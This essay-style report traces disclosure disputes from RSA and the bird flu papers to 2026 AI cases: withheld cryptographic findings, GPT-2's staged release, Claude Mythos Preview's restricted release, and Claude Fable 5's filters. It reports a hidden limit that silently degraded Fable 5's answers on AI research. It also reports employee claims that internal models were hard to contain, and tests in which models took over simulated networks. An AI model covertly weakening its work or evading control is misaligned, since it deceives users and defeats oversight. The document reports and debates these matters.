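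Apart from the secrecy orders, the government delayed very little. RSA appeared in a journal in early 1978 and later became one of the foundations of secure commerce on the internet. It is hard to say whether Inman was wrong, because the benefits of publication are public but nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what foreign messages the NSA could no longer read. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency had worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997, but academics found the same ideas within a few years of the mathematicians' discovery.

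### The bird flu papers, 2011 and 2012

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the patients known to the World Health Organization. That year two teams altered the virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health funded both teams.

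The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. On 20 December 2011 it announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The advice was not binding. The board's members explained their reasoning the next month in a commentary printed in both journals, describing the potential harm as of "unusually high magnitude". Peter Palese, a virologist in New York, replied in *Nature* under the headline "Don't censor life-saving science". He recalled that publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus in full in 2005 had drawn other scientists into useful work on vaccines and drugs.

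The government meant to give the omitted details to researchers with a legitimate need for them, a form of trusted access. *Science* made a plan for doing this a condition of its cooperation, but nobody managed to set up such a system. Flu researchers and officials who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 found no practical way to decide who should receive the details, or to keep them secret once hundreds of laboratories had them. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

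Meanwhile 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment to give governments time to discuss it. The pause lasted a year. At the end of March 2012 the board read revised manuscripts, heard from both teams and reversed its position, supporting publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a member who had voted against publication, complained in a letter that the organisers had tilted the meeting towards it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the request kept the methods out of print for about four and a half months and six months respectively. The work was not entirely secret during that time, since Fouchier had described it at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

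Fouchier also had a dispute with the Dutch government, which held that sending the manuscript to an American journal meant exporting sensitive technology and so needed a licence under European rules. Fouchier at first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. Erasmus Medical Center still challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in 2013, ruling that the experiments had a practical aim and so fell outside the exemption for basic research. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 for procedural reasons, which left open whether a virologist needs a licence to publish.

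No one has publicly traced an attack or an outbreak to either paper. That is mildly reassuring, but such attacks are so rare that a decade without one would be likely even if the papers had made them somewhat easier. The board's supporters can also point out that someone may still misuse the papers.

American officials afterwards tried to move the decision to an earlier stage, when a funder can still change an experiment, but they have not settled on rules. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an executive order superseded the 2024 US policy before it took full effect, and that its replacement was still under development in late July 2026. Zhang proposes eleven measures for a national system and puts safeguards on scientific communication among the last to introduce. The support for these safeguards comes mainly from Zhang's own extrapolation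 from neighbouring fields, which suggests how little has been measured. Scientists also hold work back without being asked, as some American life scientists reported in a 2009 survey.

### The findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. The companies had previously held back their own products, OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's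 Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but here they are withholding knowledge about other people's systems.

The government was more involved than the statement suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling officials about unexpectedly fast progress since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds, citing the New York Times, that the NSA wanted any remaining research confined to a small team working closely with it. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

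The companies seem to have agreed to secrecy but resisted the pause. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treats their joint statement as apparent confirmation that the tests continue. In the statement, the companies quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser as saying that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

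The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that on 2 December the NSA described unspecified AI discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and then joined two other agencies in saying that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true of a weakness that would take years to exploit, but readers could not tell whether this was such a case because the agencies did not name the weakness. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed, that the matter was a big deal, and that he could not give the details.

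Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. The centre has no AI model to sell, so its assessment is more credible than the companies' own. However, the NSA briefed the centre, so its assessment may not be fully independent.

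### The attack on HAWK

Five months earlier, in July 2026, Anthropic had done nearly the opposite. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* named the algorithms, described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, and explained what they implied. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme then under evaluation as a US post-quantum standard. The other sped up an attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The post linked to a draft research paper and a record of the model's reasoning, as the cryptographer Steven Bellovin noted in the mailing-list discussion *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*. The HAWK work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.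 PostQuantum.com later reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the post appeared.

Publication let outsiders check the attack on HAWK. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack like this is extremely easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can take the code and see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but a human expert still has to judge whether the theorem as stated means what people take it to mean. Cryptographers can't do either kind of check on the December findings.

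The obvious reason for the difference is that no production system used HAWK or the shortened AES, while people rely every day on the algorithms with the December weaknesses. Green was pleased about the timing of the July results. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world is choosing replacements for its old ones and can still reject the bad candidates.

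As a compromise, Anthropic privately shared drafts of its papers on lattice cryptography with outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them on 30 November. Lattice cryptography is the branch of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The main result was a quantum attack that is faster in theory, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Rumours of a catastrophe spread while the drafts circulated. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes Elliot Glazer, who called the delay a "failed attempt" at responsible disclosure and blamed Anthropic and everyone else who kept the secret for causing unnecessary panic.

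Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, drew the opposite lesson from the same events and wished that everyone had waited for the disclosure. She blamed AI hype and breathless commentary for the damage and argued that responsible communication sometimes means staying quiet for a while. On 3 December she wrote that "we are largely fine", and two days later the companies confirmed that separate, unpublished weaknesses existed. That news does not undermine her advice to trust the established institutions, but it makes her reassurance look weaker.

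Most of what cryptographers published that week came before the joint statement and dealt with the lattice papers or the NSA's warning. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, saw no immediate threat but urged preparation. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, came closest to addressing the principle at stake. She accepted caution about disclosing an attack on deployed systems but opposed any slowing of discovery. The companies used her argument against slowing discovery accurately. She also asked for coordination that includes the cryptographic research community, but the companies mention consulting only the government about the December findings. Her article discloses that she co-founded a firm that sells encryption products.

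### How software flaws are usually handled

Security researchers handle dangerous discoveries through a routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells the software's maintainers about a flaw, gives them a fixed time to repair it, and then publishes. The security firm Trail of Bits did this with two flaws in elliptic, a popular cryptographic library, one of which could let an attacker forge signatures. The maintainers had fixed only one flaw when the usual 90 days ran out, and the firm published anyway. The deadline puts pressure on the maintainers to make repairs and keeps the finder from withholding the discovery indefinitely.

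The December arrangement keeps only the private warning. OpenAI and Anthropic set no date for publication, and there is a legitimate reason for that. The owner of a software library can send out a patch for a flaw, but nobody owns the mathematics, and repairing a flaw there means replacing the algorithm in browsers, banks, cars and satellites. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, report that a June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Ninety days would be far too short, but the companies could reasonably have set a longer deadline tied to those dates.

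Software maintainers almost always want flaws fixed. The NSA wants its own side's systems to be secure, but it also intercepts other people's messages, so a weakness that nobody else knows about is valuable to it. These two duties made academics wary of Inman in 1979. In this case, the agency has told everyone to stop using the older methods, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to exploit them secretly.

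The NSA's guidance also shows that defenders can act without knowing the secret. The agency told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several widely used encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography. However, an attacker can read the same instructions and guess where to look for weaknesses.

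Whether this kind of secrecy works depends on time. A rule associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca, devised for the threat from quantum computers, helps here. If information must stay private for *x* years, and its owner needs *y* years to change over to safe encryption, then the information is safe only when

*x* + *y* < *z*

where *z* is the number of years before an adversary has a working attack. Take a diplomatic file that must stay secret for ten years, at a ministry that needs four years to convert. It is safe only if no adversary can break the old encryption for fourteen years, because adversaries can record traffic now and decrypt it later, which the NSA says they are already doing. Withholding the method can only lengthen *z*. That two American companies found weaknesses separately, within months, suggests that it won't lengthen it by much. The better use of the secret is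 to buy time for shortening *y*, and OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own conversion forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

### When a company holds the secret

Fouchier and the inventors of RSA wanted to publish, as scientists almost always do, because their careers depend on it. They also had colleagues who could embarrass anyone who pressured them. Individuals still face such pressure. Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher, found a way to cut the computing resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography to a tenth, and writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that for the first time he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He thinks defenders need to know what resources an attack would take. Companies have much less need to publish than scientists do. They can announce a finding and gain the reputation for having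 made it while keeping its content secret.

The order of events suggests that this was not mainly marketing, although the December announcement does advertise the models. The NSA had referred to the discoveries, and the Financial Times had reported where they came from, before the companies confirmed it. A firm that mainly wanted publicity would probably not have let officials and a newspaper disclose this first.

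State compulsion is worse for the person silenced than a voluntary agreement, but it can be contested. Davida could protest against a written order, the Justice Department had to ask whether the export rules were constitutional, and Erasmus Medical Center could take its government to court. When a company privately agrees to an official's request, a court has no order to review, and the cryptographers denied the finding are not party to the agreement. VandeHei admires the cooperation but likens the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Companies also choose whom to tell. Cloudflare got a briefing, while a small bank that relies on the same algorithms must act on the public warning.

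The companies also control the models used to make these discoveries. In their joint statement, they say they are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that these do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But cryptographers learn whether to trust a cipher by trying to break it. A researcher who wants to find the December weaknesses independently may therefore be refused by the models best suited to the search, much as virologists are. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, the outside experts who assessed the lattice papers, had just asked AI companies to be more open by reporting what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt had taken.

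The older disputes are a weak basis for predicting what will happen now. The academics published and no known disaster followed, but these are only two episodes, and we know about them because they became public. A finding that someone successfully suppressed would not appear among them. We also can't know what would have happened if the RSA paper had been withheld in 1977, or the flu methods in 2012. Most importantly, the scientists in the older cases wanted to publish and the state objected, while in December the authors and the state agreed, so we can learn little from the earlier scientists' success about who will push for openness now.

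Cryptographers invented a simple method that solves part of this problem. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, easy to compute and practically impossible to turn back into the text. A company could publish the hash of its full findings today and the findings themselves after the migration. Anyone could then confirm what it had known and when. The method needs care. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice paper, posted a hash of its title alone. By the next morning somebody had worked out the title, presumably by hashing likely guesses until one matched. Adding a long string of random characters to the text before hashing prevents this.

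## Models kept from general release

In the December cryptography case, the companies announced a discovery but withheld the method. Developers have also described models at length while withholding them from general release. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and both times critics suspected a publicity stunt. Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement before leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic, where he is chief executive.

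### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model, trained on the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word, could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in passable prose. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the misuses the company feared: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abuse and fakes, and automating spam. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

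OpenAI called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other laboratories could rebuild the model, but hoped that only a few would do so at first, giving researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

In May the company adopted staged release, which means releasing a model step by step to more people or in stronger versions while watching for harm. At each step it released a larger model, with size measured in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

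| Release | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, surveyed people on how believable they found each model's text. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the one before it, which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

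### What researchers objected to

Many researchers thought GPT-2 was nothing special. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, agreed that it was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier, but thought this missed the point because nobody had shown the public what such a model could do. Others objected to the publicity. François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning library Keras, called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*.

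OpenAI had given these critics some grounds for complaint. It let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, and one newspaper told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quotes the language researcher Matt Gardner, who didn't know of any researcher who had seen the full model. The announcement also ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

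The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and that outsiders could not study those risks without the model. It also rejected OpenAI's claim to be practising "responsible disclosure" (also called coordinated disclosure), because nobody could patch fake news and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, thought the decision would hurt students and poorly funded academics while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the work.

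Howard estimated that training a copy of the model in a month would cost about 50,000 dollars in rented computing, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, but a small laboratory could not. Still, he guessed that nobody would replicate the model for at least a couple of months, and he valued the warning time. Asked whether OpenAI should release it, he wrote that he did not know.

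Hugh Zhang made the most developed case for release, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power when people know about them. In his view, Photoshop did little damage because everybody learned that pictures can be faked. He wrote that if OpenAI still wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date. The Gradient also published a defense of the decision, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they release.

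### What OpenAI found about misuse

During the nine months, OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that some people there discussed misusing GPT-2 but understood little about the technology and had written no significant malicious code. The report attributes these discussions, which had declined by mid-May, to the media attention after the announcement, so the publicity seems to have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about. When OpenAI released the full model, it said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

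The fear of misuse may have been exaggerated, or the staged release may have worked. OpenAI's monitoring does not show which is true, and it could not detect misuse by the most skilled governments and criminal groups. But the staged release seems unlikely to have prevented much misuse, because others built similar models so quickly. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could build one.

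There was evidence that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further until it wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In one Cornell test, 72 percent of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped select the samples. The test measured whether people believed the text, but did not measure whether anyone would bother to use the model when people could already write propaganda themselves.

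### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that such abilities would soon spread to developers who might take less care. The project would let defenders use the model first. Eleven organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised participants up to $100 million of free use.

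Anthropic's main evidence was that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three examples, all of which the maintainers had repaired. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of a computer. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a hash of the details and promised to reveal them once the flaws were repaired.

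An attacker needs both a software flaw and an exploit, a working method of using that flaw to do something the software should forbid. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the model's skill at developing exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the restricted release. Their greatest concern was that it could combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

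One important outside check available in April was *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute tested whether the model could break into systems and retrieve hidden pieces of text. It succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model took over the network in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

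Some people outside the group of partners found this convincing enough. Willison, a software developer, thought the risks were credible and the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

### "Fear-based marketing"

That month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" in an interview on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset at OpenAI*. He compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it, then offering to sell a shelter for 100 million dollars to customers you choose. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which drew on Business Insider, he also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it.

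Altman competes with Anthropic, and his joke reverses the direction of the money. Anthropic had offered its partners 100 million dollars in free use, after which they would have to pay. Altman also conceded that there would be legitimate safety concerns and that very dangerous models would need a different kind of release. Consistent with that concession, OpenAI soon restricted the release of a security tool of its own.

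Others have applied the marketing interpretation more widely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that companies publish system cards voluntarily, although the cards resemble the side-effect warnings in drug advertisements. It cites an alarming story in OpenAI's card for GPT-4 that left out the prompts and help people had given the model, and suggests that such stories are free advertising. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (October 2026) argues that even warnings of extinction can help sell the technology.

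The same month, Alexander (2026) argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* against the idea that AI companies invented the fear of extinction. He wrote that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid. This is a good argument against the general charge but a much weaker defence of Mythos, because an executive can sincerely fear AI and still exaggerate what one model does. People who call the Mythos announcement marketing are claiming that Anthropic overstated the model's abilities, or that it wanted to sell something, and these two claims need different evidence.

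### What later tests showed

The research organisation Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), two months after the announcement. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

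Critics had said that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and that several tests were too easy to separate the two models. Similarly, in the British institute's first evaluation, the model could not complete a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, but the version the partners received completed it in three of ten attempts.

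The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262 percent more. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 such flaws by June. But the project also paid for extensive searching, and nobody knows how many of these flaws an older model would have found on the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

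Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, was one of the hardest tests for Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI's explanation is that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it.

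Anthropic did not overstate the ability that worried it most, but its claim of a leap in finding flaws has weaker support. Tests of the model cannot show whether the company also wanted publicity, and later events are consistent with either account. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell such models once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 had them. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic still got two months of free publicity before the product went on sale.

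### Which of the 2019 complaints still applied

The complaint that GPT-2 was ordinary did not apply to Mythos Preview. Several groups rebuilt GPT-2 within six months, and Howard could estimate the cost of doing so. Nobody outside a few large companies could have rebuilt Mythos Preview, and it was months ahead of other models at building exploits.

Zhang's argument for openness also works badly for software flaws, as his own distinction shows. People who know that fake articles exist will read more sceptically, but knowing that exploits exist does not protect a hospital's servers. Somebody has to write a fix, and the hospital's staff have to install it. The delay in 2026 therefore gave defenders time to write and install fixes, whereas in 2019 the public could only be told to be more suspicious.

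EFF's objection to "responsible disclosure" also lost much of its force, because software has maintainers who can repair it, and Anthropic told them about the flaws before it told the public. It promised on its Red Team blog to reveal the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it. The model itself, like GPT-2, had no release date. The complaint about the missing risk assessment largely no longer applied either, since Anthropic published a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first it had published for a model it was not selling.

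The complaints about access and publicity were almost the same in 2026 as in 2019. The outsiders given access in 2019 were journalists, and in 2026 they were mostly large companies, which is an improvement if the purpose is to repair software. But Anthropic still chose them, and an independent researcher had no better claim to the model than Anandkumar's students had to GPT-2. Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June, and since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. In 2019 OpenAI released larger models to everybody in stages, whereas Anthropic is giving more people access to much the same model. A company that expands access this way can stop partway and leave some users permanently without it.

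### Why outsiders could not check

In April, outsiders could confirm that the OpenBSD flaw was real because the maintainers had repaired it, but they could not confirm how Anthropic's model had found it, how much that had cost, or how many false leads came first. Anthropic had also picked the examples. It had a good reason to keep the unrepaired flaws secret, since publishing them would have helped attackers, but this secrecy also ruled out the most obvious check. When Anthropic reveals a particular flaw, the hash will prove that the company had written it down by 7 April, but until then outsiders cannot use the hash to judge how serious the flaw is.

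The partners could try the model, but Anthropic had selected them and was paying for their use of it. Some were still candid about its limits. Mozilla said the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw, and the maintainers of curl were openly unimpressed. The British institute had no stake in the model's sales, but it tested the model's skills in simulated networks and did not check the claim about thousands of flaws in real software.

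A developer could provide better evidence without releasing its new model. It could let an outside laboratory run that model and the previous one on the same code with the same budget, and publish both counts of confirmed flaws. This comparison would have answered most of the questions Epoch AI still had in June.

### Release after Mythos

Anthropic predicted in April that other developers would soon match its model's abilities, and by the end of the year they had. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network was much better protected than the one in the April test. However, the Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra starting access. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the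 public, so its safeguards are the main thing stopping customers from using that skill.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He also said that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and on making the model behave as intended. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The pause is harder to explain as advertising than Project Glasswing was, because it postpones the sale of every new frontier model, though its cost is probably modest for now, since the older models stay on sale. Anthropic will judge for itself when the filters have improved enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ends the pause because the filters work or because a competitor has released something better.

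Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in April 2026 feared what people would do with a model. These employees also fear what a model might do by itself, and blocking dangerous requests from users does little to prevent that. The report describes employees' beliefs, which outsiders cannot check against the test results.

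Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is true if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Restricting models to internal use would also prevent the kind of outside assessment that Mythos Preview eventually received, unless the developer invited it. Epoch AI could assess that model because outside organisations had tested it and the curl maintainers had written about what it found.

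## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, relying on filters to make a Mythos-class model safe for the public. By 1 July it had apologised for one of those filters, taken the model offline because of a government order, and brought it back with a stricter filter.

### Three visible limits and a hidden one

In its launch post, Anthropic said that safety classifiers would pass requests on three subjects to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The company said the classifiers acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

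Anthropic disclosed a fourth limit, on help with building advanced AI, in a passage of the 319-page system card but did not mention it in the post. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the original wording the next day. The limit covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development". The card gave three examples: building the systems that prepare a new model's first training text and feed it to the model, spreading the training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. On such requests, the system would weaken Fable 5's answers by the silent methods already described.

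Those methods could damage a model more than Anthropic intended. In the revised card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. The launched version did not increase those signs of distress. That finding concerns the model's apparent state, so users could not learn from it how much worse an answer had become.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. A few research groups could still lose much of a tool they relied on. If the affected organisations used Fable 5 about as much as the average customer, the system would weaken responses to roughly 30 percent of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). If they used it ten times as much, the share would be about 3 percent.

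Anthropic was unsure how dangerous it would be to speed up less careful developers. Five days before the release, it had published an essay about AI systems that might one day automate their own development. According to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the essay said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but indicated that Anthropic would not pause alone because less cautious developers would catch up. A company with this view has a reason to limit what rivals get from its model and, so far, no reason to stop using the model itself, so the hidden limit is at least consistent with Anthropic's stated position.

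### Who objected

The protest began within hours of the release. Researchers had read about the limit in the system card, although some news reports, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, gave the impression that they had discovered it by using the model. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* recounts a complaint from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Fable 5 was already filtering its work on running AI models on graphics chips. This complaint is hard to interpret because the hidden limit was designed to leave no visible sign, and the firm may have run into one of the other filters.

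Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who called Anthropic "anti-science", was more measured in his newsletter, Interconnects. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that the cybersecurity and biology filters could frustrate users but that Anthropic was within its power to impose them and was being consistent. He objected to the secrecy, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI", using the field's term for systems that do not do what people intend. He asked why the company had not built a classifier for AI research too, and concluded that the measure had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety.

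Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, had been undecided about GPT-2 in 2019 but was firmly critical of Anthropic this time. He argued that the company had kept its best model for its own frontier research while promising to sabotage anyone else who tried the same, and that as a result the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated.

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked in a post that Goldman quotes about a model that refuses to help with cancer research and then becomes "a bit dumb" about the AI part of work on Alzheimer's disease. He said he had been warning of this direction for eight months and that concentrating such abilities slows science. He treated the open refusal and the hidden weakening as one policy, and they might well feel like one to someone who uses AI to study disease.

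Goldman reports that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also joined the criticism. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the covert approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. He worried that the policy would strengthen the case against AI safety in general, while Lambert was more concerned about customers. Will Brown, of the open-source start-up Prime Intellect, said it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

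Some reactions were milder. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick praised the model without focusing on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", but he had joined Anthropic the month before.

### The reversal and its price

On 10 June, one day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," it told journalists. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests already did.

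*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company also explained why it first chose an invisible safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer has to spend time making it robust. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company warned users that the visible version would therefore block more harmless requests, at least at first.

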